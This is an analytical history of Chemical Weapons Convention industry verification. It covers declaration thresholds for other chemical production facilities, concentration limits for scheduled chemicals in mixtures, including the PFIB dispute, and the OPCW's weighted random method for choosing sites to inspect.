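Delegations could not agree whether to cover all large producers of organic chemicals or only those working with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, so the treaty covers both. Nerve agents and mustard gas contain one or more of these elements, so plants that work with them may already have equipment and staff suitable for making such weapons. *Other Chemical Production Facilities Inspections* (Mathews, 2008) lists five common types of industrial reaction, including chlorination and fluorination. Companies use these reactions to make pesticides, flame retardants, refrigerants and medicines, but they also occur in the production of nerve and blister agents.

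Trial inspections in the late 1980s included plants making organophosphorus pesticides. These plants made no scheduled chemicals, but their owners could easily have adapted them to do so. Iraq was using pesticide and multipurpose plants in its weapons programme at the time. By 1990 negotiators spoke of a "verification gap" in a treaty that covered only scheduled chemicals.

The three elements are an imperfect guide. Nitrogen mustards and the incapacitating agent BZ contain none of them. Chlorine, which is in mustard gas and phosgene, is not one of the three, but it is in so many plastics, solvents and pesticides that including it would probably have made the PSF group too large to be useful. The test also covers plants of little concern, such as a refrigerant factory that runs a single continuous process and would be hard to change.

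### Tonnes made or equipment installed

Both tests measure a site's past production, although negotiators were worried about its capability. Two governments suggested more direct approaches. In 1991 Sweden proposed a fourth Schedule that would list production processes instead of chemicals. In August 1992 Austria submitted the results of its trial along with a paper, *Proposal for the identification of 'capable facilities'*. The treaty adopted neither approach.

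The reasons were probably practical. Companies already record their output in tonnes, but someone would have to judge each plant's capability, and two governments could judge similar plants differently. The Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992) called for industry rules that were "simple to administer" and "not excessively ambitious". Time was also short. According to Mathews's article for the Harvard Sussex Program, negotiators thought the open questions about these plants might take another two years or more to settle in the normal way.

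Companies had another reason to prefer a neutral test. In 1987 the American chemical manufacturers' association advised its government against extending the treaty beyond Schedule 3. By June 1991 that association and the other main industry groups supported wide coverage, partly because it would keep some of their plants from being labelled "CW-capable" and make challenge inspections less likely. A list based on tonnage includes a company because of its size, so its government does not have to call it a potential weapons maker.

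Negotiators chose 200 tonnes to limit the number of sites that would have to be declared. Australia had estimated that a threshold of 100 tonnes might cover about 15,000 sites, and negotiators expected substantially fewer at 200. By 2009 governments had declared more than 4,700 sites. The higher threshold may not explain the whole difference, because the estimate was rough and several national authorities suspected that they had not found all their sites.

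Tonnage is a poor measure of how easily a plant could switch to making chemical weapons. A large commodity plant may have equipment built to run one reaction continuously, and much of it might have to be rebuilt to make anything else. A multipurpose plant is designed to change products, and typically has corrosion-resistant vessels and pipes, systems for treating toxic waste, and reprogrammable computer controls. Yet it may make only a few tonnes each of many medicines or pesticides and stay below both thresholds.

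In 2003 the OPCW's Director-General reported that some OCPFs were "highly relevant" to the Convention. These plants made chemicals structurally related to those in Schedule 1, and the most relevant also had flexible equipment designed to contain dangerous substances. Inspectors had learned this by visiting sites above the threshold, but they have no routine way of finding similar, smaller plants.

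Some people have argued that OCPFs matter less than other declared sites. In 2008 Detlef Maennig wrote that the Convention assigns decreasing risk to Schedule 1, Schedule 2, Schedule 3 and unscheduled chemicals, and to the facilities that make them. Mathews replied that it ranks only the scheduled chemicals, not facilities. His 2008 presentation compared a laboratory that makes one gram of sarin a year with a multipurpose pesticide plant that makes thousands of tonnes of product and could readily make sarin. Negotiators had found such comparisons too difficult and left them to the Technical Secretariat. Mathews's argument is stronger, because a harmless product is little evidence of what else the equipment could make.

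There is still a good case for a simple tonnage rule. Mathews describes the list as a confidence-building measure that works if inspectors visit a representative sample of sites in all the countries that have them. An Australian survey in the late 1980s found that if routine inspections stopped at Schedule 2, more than 80 per cent of States Parties would receive none. Adding Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs would extend inspections to a majority of countries. A uniform threshold suits this confidence-building purpose better than an engineering test that each government might apply differently. But inspecting a sample of listed sites, however well chosen, provides no assurance about the small multipurpose plants that are not on the list.

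### What the declaration leaves out

For each site, the government reports the name, owner and address, the main activities, and the approximate number of plants making the relevant chemicals. For sites producing more than 200 tonnes, it also reports total output in one of three bands: under 1,000 tonnes, 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, or over 10,000 tonnes. For PSF plants, it reports how many the site has and the output of each, in bands divided at 200, 1,000 and 10,000 tonnes. Part IX does not require the names of the chemicals, the raw materials, the production capacity or the type of equipment.

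The "main activities" entry should be the most informative item. Negotiators wanted it to describe a site well enough for the Secretariat to judge the site's relevance, but they left the details to the Preparatory Commission, which set up the OPCW before 1997. The Commission reduced the entry to codes from the Standard International Trade Classification, a system for trade statistics. These codes cover broad product groups and refer to what the site finally sells. If a company synthesises a sulphur compound and turns it into a dye on the same site, the code may show only that the site makes dyes.

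Mathews thinks the format took this form because the Commission was concentrating on Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 sites, which had early inspection deadlines. The Conference of the States Parties never formally adopted the format, so governments could change it without amending the treaty. Mathews found it odd that companies often published more about their work in brochures and on their websites than the OPCW received in declarations.

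Later changes have been modest. The 2022 revision of the OPCW handbook described the product groups more accurately and added a flowchart to help governments decide whether a chemical is a DOC. In March 2009, the Secretariat had proposed going further by asking governments to state whether a site's equipment works in batches or continuously, and whether it is dedicated to one product or multipurpose. This would have given the OPCW some information about capability without changing the thresholds.

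### What inspectors have to find out

An inspection team may arrive without knowing which chemicals the site makes. It has to learn this from the company, see what kind of equipment is in use, and check that the government has put the site in the right category. Of the 390 OCPFs that the Secretariat selected between 2000 and 2006, 24 turned out not to be inspectable because of inaccurate or late declarations.

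These inspections are meant to check the declaration and rule out Schedule 1 chemicals. Negotiators had also considered having inspectors confirm that there was no sign of weapons production, but they dropped this broader aim as part of the compromise. Inspectors may take samples to look for undeclared chemicals from any Schedule. The host government can limit what inspectors see, even in the plants that put the site on the list. As at Schedule 3 sites, inspectors can consult records only if both sides agree.

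The 24-hour limit is the same for a site with one reaction vessel and a site with a hundred plants. *Maximizing the Security Benefits from the First Review Conference* (Pearson, 2002) reports that a workshop of officials and other experts in Bratislava questioned whether 24 hours was enough. By contrast, a West German trial in 1989 found that inspectors could establish within a few hours, with a high degree of certainty, that a factory was doing nothing prohibited. However, that trial covered only one factory, and the government that ran it was promoting this type of inspection.

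Pearson also suggested that these inspections should increasingly aim to check whether a site is consistent with its declaration. This is a weak test because the declaration contains so little. A site that makes roughly the declared amount of products in roughly the right group will pass, whatever else its equipment could do. The search for Schedule 1 chemicals is a better test, although it mainly shows what is on the site that day.

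### Does fermentation count as synthesis?

Industry makes many organic chemicals with living organisms or enzymes, for example by fermenting sugar into alcohol. Part IX does not specify whether these chemicals count as "produced by synthesis". Delegations disagreed on whether to include biochemical processes, and according to Mathews they chose this phrase because each side could read it in its own way.

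If fermentation counts, governments may have to list many sites that few people would associate with chemical weapons. A brewery that makes about five million litres of ordinary beer a year produces some 200 tonnes of alcohol, and a fuel ethanol plant can produce far more. But if fermentation is excluded, a factory can avoid declaration by switching to it while making the same amount of the same product.

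The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, a group of independent experts, concluded in 1999 that there was no longer a clear scientific distinction between chemical and biological processes, and that governments should declare any biological production of scheduled chemicals. A working group of the Board took up the question of unscheduled chemicals in 2011. Its final report, *Convergence of Chemistry and Biology* (2014), found that governments were following different practices. The group advised that "produced by synthesis" should cover any process designed to form a chemical substance, a view the Board had already endorsed at its September 2012 session.

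The group thought that detailed exemptions, for instance for makers of alcoholic drinks and biofuels, might be scientifically justified. It also asked the Secretariat to study whether anyone could realistically convert a biological plant to make chemicals of concern. This matters because the argument for listing OCPFs is that they could be converted. The group considered biological methods of limited use for making scheduled chemicals at the time, and costly to scale up. It was more concerned about highly potent toxins, but a 200-tonne threshold has little relevance to substances that are dangerous in tiny amounts.

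Wide coverage with exemptions seems more consistent, since the Conference already counts biological production for Schedule 1. It would require governments to agree on a list of exemptions. The question has become more pressing as the industry has changed. The 2014 report cited an estimate that biological processes would account for about 10 per cent of chemical production by 2020.

The Director-General agreed with the working group's report in comments to the OPCW Executive Council. Expert advice does not bind governments, though, and the Secretariat's work on "production by synthesis" was still on the agenda of the OPCW advisory board's twenty-fourth session in 2016. The OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2023) named biotechnology among the fields with notable recent advances. The Conference had apparently still not settled what "production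 by synthesis" means by late 2026, so each government must decide whether its fermentation plants belong on the list.

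## How dilute a mixture must be to escape declaration, 1997 to 2009

The weight thresholds for Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 count only the listed chemical, but factories often handle these chemicals in solutions, blends and waste. The 1993 treaty generally exempted mixtures with a "low concentration" of a listed chemical from site declarations, without giving a percentage. The Conference of the States Parties set a percentage limit for most of these chemicals in 2000, but did not set one for the three toxic chemicals in Part A of Schedule 2 until 2009.

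### Why a weight threshold needs a concentration limit

A large plant can exceed a weight threshold through impurities alone. Suppose a company makes 20,000 tonnes of a solvent a year, and 0.01 per cent of it is a Schedule 2 precursor that forms in a side reaction. The solvent contains 2 tonnes of the precursor, twice the declaration threshold. The company neither sells the precursor nor tries to separate it, but without an exemption the government would have to declare the site. Companies would also have to test their products for traces of every listed chemical.

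Under Part VII of the Verification Annex, which appears in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, a dilute mixture can be worth declaring because of "the ease of recovery from the mixture" and the total weight of the listed chemical in it. Both tests are sensible, since anyone who wants the chemical must first extract it, and several tonnes matter more than a few kilograms. But ease of recovery depends on what else is in the mixture, so it is much harder to write into a regulation than a percentage. The negotiators left it to the Conference to turn these tests into guidelines for both Schedule 2 and Schedule 3.

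The exemption affects only reporting and routine inspection, not the ban itself.

### The 30 per cent rule

The Preparatory Commission had not agreed on guidelines for dilute mixtures when the treaty entered into force in 1997, so governments wrote their own limits. In April 1998 the Director-General reported that national regulations differed. The Conference agreed in July 1999 on how a common limit would work, but not on the number. Under OPCW's *Guidelines for Provisions Regarding Scheduled Chemicals in Low Concentrations* (1999), a government had to declare a site for a mixture only if the amount of the listed chemical exceeded the declaration threshold and its concentration exceeded a limit "yet to be determined".

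On 19 May 2000 the Conference decided that governments need not declare mixtures containing 30 per cent or less of a Schedule 2 precursor or any Schedule 3 chemical. It asked them to apply this rule by 1 January 2002. The decision, which the OPCW handbook reprints, includes no reason for the figure.

Two examples in the Code of Federal Regulations show how such a limit works. In both, a plant handles 800 kilograms of pure thiodiglycol in a year and another 300 kilograms in a mixture. If the mixture is 32 per cent thiodiglycol, the total is 1,100 kilograms, which is above the 1-tonne threshold, and the company must declare it. If the mixture is 25 per cent thiodiglycol, the 300 kilograms do not count and the plant stays below the threshold.

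The limit is easy to apply, because a company usually knows roughly what is in its products. But it does not depend on the total weight of the listed chemical or how easily it can be recovered. A plant that makes 10,000 tonnes of a 25 per cent solution produces 2,500 tonnes of the listed chemical without having to declare any of it. The 2003 decision on purification narrowed this exemption only for plants that later concentrate the mixture.

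Two days earlier, the Conference had set stricter Schedule 2 limits for trade with countries outside the treaty. A ban on such trade had just taken effect, and the Conference exempted only consumer goods and, among other products, those containing no more than 10 per cent of a precursor or 1 per cent of a Part A chemical. A company can therefore make an industrial product with 20 per cent thiodiglycol without declaring it, but cannot sell it to a country outside the treaty. The stricter limits make sense because the OPCW cannot routinely inspect the buyer.

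### PFIB and the nine-year delay

By May 2000, governments had accepted a limit of 1 per cent for exports of Part A chemicals. This had little effect on their companies, because there was hardly any trade in these chemicals. A limit for declarations was harder to agree on. The Conference asked the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board to study the question and hoped to decide in 2001. The Board reported in February of that year, but the Conference did not decide until December 2009.

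Two of the three chemicals, BZ and amiton, have almost no commercial use. The third, PFIB, is a waste product of making fluoromonomers, according to the Federal Register's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2023). Fluoromonomers are the building blocks of fluoropolymers, plastics such as those in non-stick coatings. A fluoromonomer producer can therefore have a Schedule 2 chemical on site without intending to make or sell it.

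A large plant can easily exceed the weight threshold for PFIB, which is 100 kilograms a year. A 1,000-tonne stream containing 0.02 per cent PFIB holds 200 kilograms of it. Burning the waste does not remove the obligation to declare, because burning counts as consumption. For many of these plants, whether they had to declare would depend more on the concentration limit than on the weight threshold.

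There was a good case for setting PFIB's limit below 30 per cent. PFIB is itself poisonous, while a precursor needs at least one more reaction to make a toxic agent, and negotiators had already given PFIB a weight threshold a tenth of the one for precursors. But PFIB is an unwanted waste, and the plants that produce it are often already on the OPCW's list of other chemical production facilities (OCPFs). Putting them under the Schedule 2 rules would add detailed declarations and longer inspections at sites whose main products are not on any Schedule.

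PFIB was still the main subject of the talks in 2004. An American diplomatic cable from that March, later published by WikiLeaks, describes a round of consultations led by a British official, who had circulated a revised draft decision and a British paper on the risk that PFIB could contribute to the spread of chemical weapons. Delegations mostly discussed that risk and what concentration limit it justified.

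The dispute over captive use, which lasted until November 2004, probably slowed the talks too, because much the same question arises when a plant forms PFIB and destroys it on the spot. In 2003 the Conference listed captive use and the method for determining low concentrations together as matters that needed more work.

American law was another obstacle. In October 1998, before any international limit existed, Congress barred the government from requiring reports or routine inspections for mixtures with less than 10 per cent of a Schedule 2 chemical. If the Conference chose a lower figure, the United States would either have to amend its law or fail to comply with the agreed rule.

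In April 2008 a special session of the Conference, held to review the treaty, "noted with concern" that the issue was still unresolved. It urged the Executive Council to "resume work promptly", which suggests that the talks had lapsed.

### The two-part rule of 2009

The Conference settled the matter on 2 December 2009 with OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Low-Concentration Limits* (2009). Mixtures with 1 per cent or less of a Part A chemical are exempt from declaration, whatever the quantity. Mixtures with more than 1 per cent and up to 10 per cent are exempt only if the yearly amount of the chemical is below the inspection threshold (1 tonne for PFIB and amiton, 10 kilograms for BZ). Above 10 per cent, the ordinary declaration threshold applies.

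The middle band looks like a compromise between limits of 1 and 10 per cent. It is also closer to the treaty text than the 30 per cent rule is, because it takes total weight into account. A fluoromonomer plant with a weak waste stream stays exempt only if it is small.

A site that handles PFIB only in the middle band therefore has nothing to declare until it reaches 1 tonne, and above that it is open to routine inspection. It skips the usual stage in which a site must declare but cannot be routinely inspected.

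Below the middle band, total weight again does not matter. A 1,000-tonne stream with 0.5 per cent PFIB contains 5 tonnes of it and is exempt. This is reasonable if PFIB is hard to recover from such a weak mixture, but the exemption applies without any test of whether it is.

The checklists in the 2022 revision of the OPCW handbook give the Part A limit as 1 per cent and leave out the middle band. A government that relied on them could ask companies to declare more than the Conference requires.

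### One waste stream under two national rules

Suppose two companies each run a fluoromonomer plant that produces 40 tonnes of waste a year, of which 5 per cent, or 2 tonnes, is PFIB.

The first company is in a country that applies the 2009 decision. Its waste is in the middle band, and 2 tonnes is above the inspection threshold, so the government must declare the site under Schedule 2, and the company can expect a full Schedule 2 inspection within a year.

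The second company is in the United States, where PFIB counts only in mixtures that contain at least 10 per cent of it, so for declaration purposes the plant has produced none. The site may still be on the OCPF list because of its main product, but inspections of OCPF sites are shorter and depend on random selection.

The table shows what happens to this stream and four others under the 2009 decision and under the American rules before and after they changed in July 2023.

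| Waste in a year | PFIB in it | US rule until July 2023 (30%) | US rule since then (10%) | 2009 decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 t at 5% | 2 t | Exempt | Exempt | Declarable and inspectable |
| 10 t at 5% | 500 kg | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| 10 t at 20% | 2 t | Exempt | Declarable and inspectable | Declarable and inspectable |
| 1 t at 40% | 400 kg | Declarable | Declarable | Declarable |
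| 1,000 t at 0.5% | 5 t | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

The first company has to do work that its rival avoids, and most of it probably comes from inspections. In the Federal Register, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated the paperwork for all American Schedule 2 declarations at 762 hours. Inspections under all parts of the treaty's industry rules took 12,117 hours. The two figures are not directly comparable because the inspection figure covers many more sites. Still, an inspection occupies staff for days, while a declaration is a few forms.

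### How far national rules match today

The 2009 decision set no deadline. Governments were to carry it out "as soon as practicable", in accordance with their constitutional processes. In July 2011 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2011) asked American companies how a lower limit would affect them, and said it was considering a two-tier exemption like the Conference's. The final rule came on 3 July 2023 and had only one tier. It lowered the limit for Part A chemicals from 30 to 10 per cent, the lowest the 1998 law allows.

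The bureau expected the change to create few new reporting duties, if any, and pointed out that fluoromonomer producers were already subject to "regular, thorough site inspections" as OCPFs. This argument is only partly convincing, because an OCPF declaration does not mention by-products and the OPCW has no obligation to visit any particular site. The American government also considers weaker PFIB mixtures worth controlling, since its export licensing rules cover concentrations well below 10 per cent.

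The next table compares the Conference's limits with the American regulations in April 2026, as given in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Activities Involving Schedule 2 Chemicals* and *Activities Involving Schedule 3 Chemicals*.

| Chemicals | Exempt under the Conference's decisions | Exempt in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, Part A | 1% or less; above 1% and up to 10% if the yearly amount is below the inspection threshold | Less than 10% |
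| Schedule 2, Part B | 30% or less | Less than 30% |
| Schedule 3 | 30% or less | Less than 80% |

The largest difference is in Schedule 3, where the Conference had asked for its 30 per cent limit to apply from 2002. A plant that makes 1,000 tonnes of a mixture containing 60 per cent phosphorus trichloride, a nerve agent precursor, has produced 600 tonnes of the chemical. The site is declarable and open to inspection under the agreed rule, but the 600 tonnes do not count under the American rule.

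The two rules almost agree on Schedule 2 precursors, except that a mixture of exactly 30 per cent counts in the United States but not under the Conference's decision. The American rule uses the percentage by volume or by weight, whichever is lower, while the Conference's decisions do not specify either. A dense chemical makes up a smaller share of a mixture by volume than by weight, so the American method can exempt a mixture that another country counts.

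The American 80 per cent limit applies to imports and exports as well as production, which adds to the mismatches in trade figures. Some governments collect data on mixtures below the agreed limits, and the OPCW asks them in its handbook to leave those mixtures out of their declarations.

Governments that use the same limit can still apply it differently. One widely traded flame retardant contains two Schedule 2 precursors, and the lesser one often makes up less than 30 per cent of the product. Exporters tend to report only the main ingredient, while importers often report the weight of the whole product. If a 100-tonne shipment were 70 per cent one precursor and 20 per cent the other, the exporter would report 70 tonnes and the importer 100.

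In 2013 another review conference called for faster action from governments that had not yet carried out the Part A decision. In July 2025 the Technical Secretariat sent out OPCW's *Fifteenth Survey on the Implementation of Decision C-14/DEC.4* (2025), which asked governments whether they had put the limits into law, whether they expected to do so in 2026 and what difficulties they foresaw. It was meant for those that had not yet told the Secretariat or needed to update their answers. A country that has not replied may still have a law that complies, and countries without a fluorochemical industry have little reason to hurry. But more than 15 years after the decision, the Secretariat still could not assume that the same PFIB stream would have to be declared in every State Party.

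## How the OPCW chooses which plants to visit, 2000 to 2026

The thresholds leave far more plants open to inspection than the OPCW can visit. For 2015, it had 4,278 inspectable other chemical production facilities (OCPFs) and a budget for 169 inspections of them, according to *Data Analytics and the CWC* (Gulay and Forman, 2015). The OPCW selects from the plants above the threshold at random, and governments have disagreed since the first selection in 2000 about what each plant's chance of being chosen should be.

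### Three weighting factors and a cap

The Technical Secretariat must choose OCPFs at random, using three weighting factors: geographical spread, what it knows about each site, and proposals from States Parties. In the treaty's third year, the Conference of the States Parties was supposed to decide how the proposals would count. The treaty lists only the first two factors for Schedule 3 sites.

The Conference could also decide how to divide inspections between PSF plants and other plants. If it did not, the annex left that division to the Secretariat's expertise.

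The yearly cap on Schedule 3 and OCPF inspections in a country is three plus 5 per cent of its declared sites, up to a maximum of 20, which it reaches at 340 sites. The largest share of sites that inspectors can visit in a year therefore shrinks as a country declares more of them.

| Declared Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs | Most inspections in a year | Largest share of sites visited |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 30% |
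| 40 | 5 | 12.5% |
| 100 | 8 | 8% |
| 340 | 20 | 5.9% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

Some countries come close to the limit. India apparently received 19 inspections in these two categories in 2019 and another 19 in the first eleven months of 2024, according to the National Authority CWC.

### Drawing a country, then a site

In the first method, a computer drew a country and then a site within it. During the first year, a country's chance of being drawn was proportional to the cube root of its number of inspectable sites, so a country with 1,000 sites was ten times as likely to be drawn as a country with one. From November 2001, the Secretariat gave every country the same chance, to spread inspections more widely.

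Within the chosen country, a site's chance of selection depended on its production band and on whether inspectors had already been there. The biggest producers were the most likely to be selected. In a 2008 review, the OPCW acknowledged that more than half of the sites inspected under this rule made bulk chemicals such as methanol, formaldehyde and urea, in plants that were built for one product and hard to adapt.

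The Secretariat then developed a score called A14, which took into account the number of plants on a site, the presence of PSF plants and the trade codes for the site's products. It favoured medium-sized producers over the largest ones. The proportion of flexible, technically advanced plants among the chosen sites rose.

The score did not change the equal odds of selection for each country, so plants in countries with few sites were much more likely to be inspected. By the end of 2006, inspectors had visited every inspectable OCPF in 17 countries with small chemical industries, and at least half of the sites in another 19. Together these 36 countries had declared fewer than 4 per cent of the world's inspectable OCPFs. The five countries with the most sites had about 67 per cent of the total, but inspectors had visited only 1.1 per cent of their sites.

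### Why governments' proposals never counted

Several proposed selection methods would have let governments nominate sites. Sengupta and Hassan, in *Optimal Site Selection Strategy for Inspection Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, describe a March 2004 proposal by the United States and Switzerland to base each site's chance of selection partly on "nomination points" from other governments. A Dutch diplomat leading the consultations presented another version in May 2005.

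On 22 May 2007 the consultations produced a third version, which combined geographical, technical and nomination points. Three days later the Director-General announced a new method that kept the geographical and technical points but dropped the nominations. He could change the weighting of the first two factors himself, but nominations needed a decision by the Conference, which had long since missed its deadline. In its 2008 review, the OPCW reported "divergent views" on the question and called a resolution overdue.

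Both sides probably had good reasons. A nomination would let a government act on a suspicion without the open accusation that a challenge inspection involves, but it could also let a government send inspectors to the factories of political or commercial rivals.

The Director-General called the 2007 method an interim measure because it lacked the third factor. The method that replaced it, which the OPCW has used since 2012, is also interim.

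### One draw for all sites

Starting with inspections in January 2008, the computer drew sites directly instead of choosing a country first. Half of a site's chance of selection came from geography and half from its A14 score.

The geographical half starts by giving each country one point plus half the square root of its number of inspectable sites. A country with 100 sites gets 1 + 10/2 = 6 points, and a country with 400 sites gets 1 + 20/2 = 11, less than twice as many. The table compares this rule with the two earlier ones and with a draw in which every site has the same chance.

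| Rule for countries | Chance of the country with 400 sites, compared with the one with 100 | Chance of one site in the larger country, compared with one in the smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Cube root (first year) | 1.6 times | 0.40 times |
| Equal odds (from November 2001) | Same | 0.25 times |
| One plus half the square root (from 2008) | 1.8 times | 0.46 times |
| Proportional to number of sites (never used) | 4 times | Same |

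The first results were in line with the aim. A US State Department diplomatic cable, *CWC* (2009), compared the 118 OCPF inspections of 2008 with those of 2007. In 2008, more inspections took place in countries with many declared sites, and a larger share were at sites of high or medium relevance. Some governments nevertheless criticized the new method.

Sengupta and Hassan, partly funded by the Indian ministry responsible for chemicals, tested the square-root rule mathematically. They looked for the rule that would maximise the expected number of countries in which inspectors found at least one violation. They counted countries instead of violations because one discovery would justify closer inspection of that country. Using the numbers of sites declared by December 2006, they found that equal odds achieved 91 to 97 per cent of the best possible result, depending on the assumptions, and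 the 2008 rule at least 98 per cent.

Under their ideal rule, a country's chance of selection stops rising at 340 sites. The cap does not rise beyond that point either, so a higher chance would be of little use.

The study supports the 2008 rule but suggests that the choice between these rules affects fairness more than detection. Its main weakness is that it assumes every inspection has the same chance of finding a violation, so it cannot show whether inspectors were going to the right kinds of plant.

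### The A15 score

In June 2011 two ambassadors who had led further consultations recommended targeting inspections better without asking governments to declare more information. This was a severe restriction because, as the Secretariat had pointed out in 2008, its score already used the main information in the declarations, so adjusting the formula would have a limited effect.

The revised score, A15, appears in the OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology for the Selection* (2011):

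A15 = N^1.5 × M × G × P × A

| Factor | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| N | Plants on the site that make unscheduled discrete organic chemicals, including PSF plants | The number of plants, raised to the power of 1.5 |
| M | The site's yearly production | 1 for 200 to 1,000 tonnes; 3 for 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes; 1 for 10,000 tonnes or more |
| G | Product group, by international trade code | 7 for codes 515, 541, 542 and 591; 3 for 514, 516, 522, 523, 525, 571–575, 579, 581–583, 598 and 599; 1 for 511–513, 524, 531–533, 551, 553, 554, 562, 592, 593 and 597 |
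| P | PSF plants | 7 if the site has at least one; 1 if it has none |
| A | Time since the last inspection | 1 if there was none in the previous ten years; otherwise the number of years since the last one, divided by 10 |

G is the only factor that differs from the A14 score. The Secretariat re-sorted the product codes based on what inspectors had seen at the sites. The codes with a G of 7 include those for medicines and pesticides. Plastics have a G of 3, and alcohols, soaps and fertilisers have a G of 1.

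For example, a pesticide works might have four plants, including one PSF plant, make 5,000 tonnes a year and never have been inspected. Four to the power of 1.5 is 8, so its score is 8 × 3 × 7 × 7 × 1 = 1,176. If inspectors had visited it two years earlier, A would be 0.2 and the score about 235. A methanol works with a single plant that makes 200,000 tonnes a year has a weight of 1 for every factor, so its score is 1.

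The weights for production are a response to the first two years, when the largest producers had the best chance of selection and were often the least relevant. But because production is scored in bands, a site that raises its production from 9,900 to 10,100 tonnes loses two thirds of its score, even if it makes the extra 200 tonnes with the same equipment.

Inspection results support giving PSF plants extra weight, though not the number seven in particular. Of the sites inspected between 2000 and 2006, 59 per cent of those with a PSF plant had batch equipment that could make several products, the type that is easiest to convert, compared with 14 per cent of the others.

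The product codes are less reliable because they may describe only what a site sells. A site that turns its own sulphur compound into a dye could have a G of 1 instead of 7, and PSF status would compensate for this only if one of its plants made more than 30 tonnes of the compound.

The score includes no direct information about equipment. When the Secretariat proposed adding such information to declarations, the US State Department doubted that it would help. An American analysis of the seven OCPFs inspected in the United States in 2008 suggested that the extra information would not have led inspectors to more relevant sites. Seven sites are too few to settle the question, and the American delegation asked the Secretariat to repeat the analysis for all 118 inspections that year.

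### Three pools for first visits and one for repeats

Since 2012 the Secretariat has sorted sites into pools before the draw. It ranks each country's unvisited OCPFs by A15 score and puts the top third in pool A, the middle third in pool B and the bottom third in pool C. It then merges the countries' pools into a single worldwide pool for each letter. Pool D contains sites that have already had an inspection. According to Gulay and Forman, it also includes sites that inspectors have visited only under the rules for scheduled chemicals.

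The Director-General first reserves a share of the year's OCPF inspections for pool D. This share was 5 per cent from 2005 to 2011, under the earlier methods, and had risen to 20 per cent by 2014. Of the remaining inspections, 85 per cent go to pool A, 10 per cent to pool B and 5 per cent to pool C. In 2015 this meant 34 repeat visits to plants in pool D and 135 first visits, about 115 of them to pool A, 13 or 14 to pool B and 7 to pool C.

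Ranking sites within each country keeps sites from many countries in pool A, but it weakens the targeting of high-scoring sites. A country with only low-scoring sites still has about a third of them in pool A, while a country with many high-scoring sites has some of them in pool B or C. If a country has only one unvisited site, the rounding rules put it in pool B whatever its score. Each pool's share is a third of a site, which the Secretariat rounds to the nearest whole number for pool A, up for pool B and down for pool C.

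### From a score to a chance of inspection

Within each pool, the computer uses the same kind of draw as in 2008. A country's geographical points now depend on how many sites it has in that pool. Its technical points are one plus half the square root of those sites' combined A15 scores. The computer converts both sets of points to shares of the worldwide total, and the average of the two shares is the country's chance of being picked in each draw.

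It then divides the country's chance among its sites, splitting the geographical half equally and the technical half in proportion to their scores.

This greatly reduces the effect of a high score. Suppose the pesticide works and the methanol works are the only pool D sites in a country, both were last inspected more than ten years ago, and their scores are 1,176 and 1. If the country's geographical and technical shares are equal, the pesticide works gets half of the geographical share and nearly all of the technical share, or about 75 per cent of the country's total chance of inspection. The methanol works gets the other 25 per cent, so the pesticide works is only about three times as likely to be inspected, even though its score is more than a thousand times as high.

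According to Gulay and Forman, staff check the data and run several simulations before the official draw. They then freeze the data, and the Director-General runs the program. If a country reaches its cap, its surplus inspections go to sites in other countries, in the order of selection.

The data can be quite old. For the 2022 inspections, the Secretariat used the declarations it had on 5 November 2021, which described production in 2020. A site may be left out of the draw if its government sends the declaration late.

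### How well the targeting works

The OPCW evaluates the method in public reports and counts a score of 100 or more as high relevance. The table compares high-scoring sites' share of all inspectable OCPFs with their share of inspections. The figures come from the 2015, 2020, 2022 and 2023 editions of the OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology*.

| Inspection year | High-scoring sites' share of all sites | Their share of inspections | Inspection share divided by site share |
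|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 17% | 47% | 2.8 |
| 2019 | 16% | 31% | 1.9 |
| 2021 (planned) | 22% | 37% | 1.7 |
| 2022 (planned) | 22% | 40% | 1.8 |

The method clearly favours high-scoring sites, but less than it did in its early years. It has also fallen short of the OPCW's 2011 simulations, which predicted that about 54 per cent of inspections would be at such sites. The 2020 report partly explains this by noting that each year's inspections leave fewer high-scoring sites unvisited.

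The figures for 2021 and 2022 are based on planned inspections, not completed ones. The pandemic disrupted inspections in 2021, and the 2022 evaluation used a plan of 162 inspections although the budget covered only 110. The plans are still a fair test of the selection method because the draw does not depend on whether inspectors can travel.

Nearly all of the targeting comes from dividing sites into pools. In 2022 the median score was 55 in pool A, 9 in pool B and 1 in pool C, and most inspections went to pool A. The OPCW found that a site's score had "little to no impact" on selection within a pool. Sites with scores of 100 or more made up 37 per cent of pool A and 42 per cent of the sites chosen from it. Sites with scores below 10 made up 14 per cent of the pool but 25 per cent of those chosen, so the least relevant sites in pool A were chosen more often than they would have been in a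 draw that ignored scores.

The geographical points are the most likely reason. Many of the low-scoring sites in pool A are probably in countries with few pool A sites, so each site has a large share of its country's points. The cap may also contribute, because it moves inspections away from countries with large industries. In 2014 the OPCW found that this had shifted some inspections from high-scoring to medium-scoring sites.

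The OPCW's overall verdict on the method has changed more than the evidence. Its 2020 report found that the method had only "partially" achieved its goals and recommended changing the calculation so that scores would count for more within each pool. The next two evaluations in the table again found that scores had little effect within the pools, but they dropped the recommendation and concluded that the method achieved its goals.

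### The 2019 changes and the shortage of unvisited sites

Under guidelines that the Executive Council approved in 2011, the Secretariat should carry out inspections each year in at least 50 per cent, and if possible 60 per cent, of the countries with inspectable industrial facilities, counting all four categories of facility. It should also give priority to unvisited sites and leave no more than about eight years between inspections in any one country.

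The number of countries receiving OCPF inspections fell from 47 in 2014 to 37 in 2019. Some governments complained that inspectors were returning to the same sites too often. The A factor lowers the score of a recently visited site, but it probably did little to prevent repeat inspections because scores have little effect within a pool.

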